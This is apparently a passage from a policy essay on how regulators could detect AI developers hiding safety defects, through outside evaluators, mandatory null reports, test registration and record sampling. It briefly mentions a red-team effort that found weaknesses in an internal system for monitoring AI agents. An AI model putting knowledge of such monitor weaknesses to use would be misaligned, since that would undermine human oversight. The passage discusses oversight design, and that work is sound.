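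### Letting outsiders examine the model

All of these designs are weaker when a developer that withholds findings is unlikely to be caught. Evaluators who can examine a model's internals would make getting caught more likely, and they can find problems the developer has missed. Charnock and colleagues cite David Rein of METR, who spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal system for monitoring its AI agents and found several new weaknesses.

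In the example, let *q* be the chance that outsiders discover the defect. The developer's expected loss is 50*q* − 4 if it finds the defect and stays silent, and 20*q* if it doesn't look. When *q* is 0.1, these losses are 1 and 2, so the developer looks and stays silent. If evaluators raise *q* to 0.2, the losses become 6 and 4, so the developer stops looking. Disclosure gives the smallest loss only when *q* is above 0.3. A weak inspection could therefore discourage developers from searching without leading them to disclose anything. This matters less if the evaluators search well themselves.

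Current American rules don't guarantee any inspection. California and New York require large developers to disclose the extent to which outside evaluators helped assess catastrophic risks, but a developer can comply by reporting that none did. An earlier version of California's law, SB 53, would have required annual outside audits starting in 2030.

The strongest objection is that the developer usually chooses the evaluator and decides what it may see, as OpenAI did when, by Mowshowitz's account, it excluded the wiki incident. Licensing evaluators, as the FRONTIER Act proposes, would keep out incompetent ones but wouldn't solve this if developers could still pick the most lenient one. A regulator could instead assign the evaluator and let it choose which versions and records to examine. The evaluator could work on the developer's computers to protect the weights from theft, provided it could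 check that it had the right version of the model.

### How a regulator could notice a missing report

When a developer reports no defects, regulators can't tell whether it found any, and neither can customers. Under OpenAI's governance framework, for example, company staff decide whether the law requires a report on each safety incident, and nobody outside the company sees the incidents they decide don't require one.

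The simplest remedy is to require developers to report even when they find no defect, stating which tests they ran and on which version of the model. A developer hiding a known defect would then have to make a false statement, which is riskier than silence and which employees may refuse to sign. The requirement would also remove much of the benefit of the doubt that silent sellers get in Dye's model.

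A regulator could also ask developers to register important tests before running them, as drug companies do with clinical trials. If a registered test had no published result by the deadline, the regulator would know to ask for it. Developers could still run an unregistered test first and register it only if they liked the result, so inspectors would need to compare the register with records of computer use.

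Under SB 53, a California developer that removes information from a document it has to publish must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as is safe, and keep the full version for five years. But this doesn't cover a finding that was never in the document. A better rule would make developers keep raw test results and a list of the cases they decided not to report.

If a developer keeps complete records, a regulator could compare a random sample of them with the developer's reports. Suppose the developer has 100 reportable findings and has withheld 10. An inspector who checks 20 findings at random has about a 90 percent chance of discovering at least one that is missing from the reports. If the developer keeps its worst findings out of the records, the sample won't reveal them, and the regulator has to depend on employees, who could point an inspector to a single missing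 test if they are protected from retaliation.

Hochberg would also require developers to report incidents, repairs and independent checks of the results to an independent body. This would help a regulator notice another kind of missing report, where a developer announces that it has fixed a defect but never shows that the fix worked.

Regulators also need staff who can understand the findings. California's Office of Emergency Services mainly prepares for disasters such as wildfires and earthquakes, and New York's Department of Financial Services mainly supervises banks and insurers. New York will at least charge large developers to fund its new office, and that money could pay for specialists.

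That office can also adopt more reporting requirements without new legislation. From January, it could start the process of requiring developers to report near misses, or to state when they found nothing. If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act with its original limits on state rules, New York could lose this power before using it.
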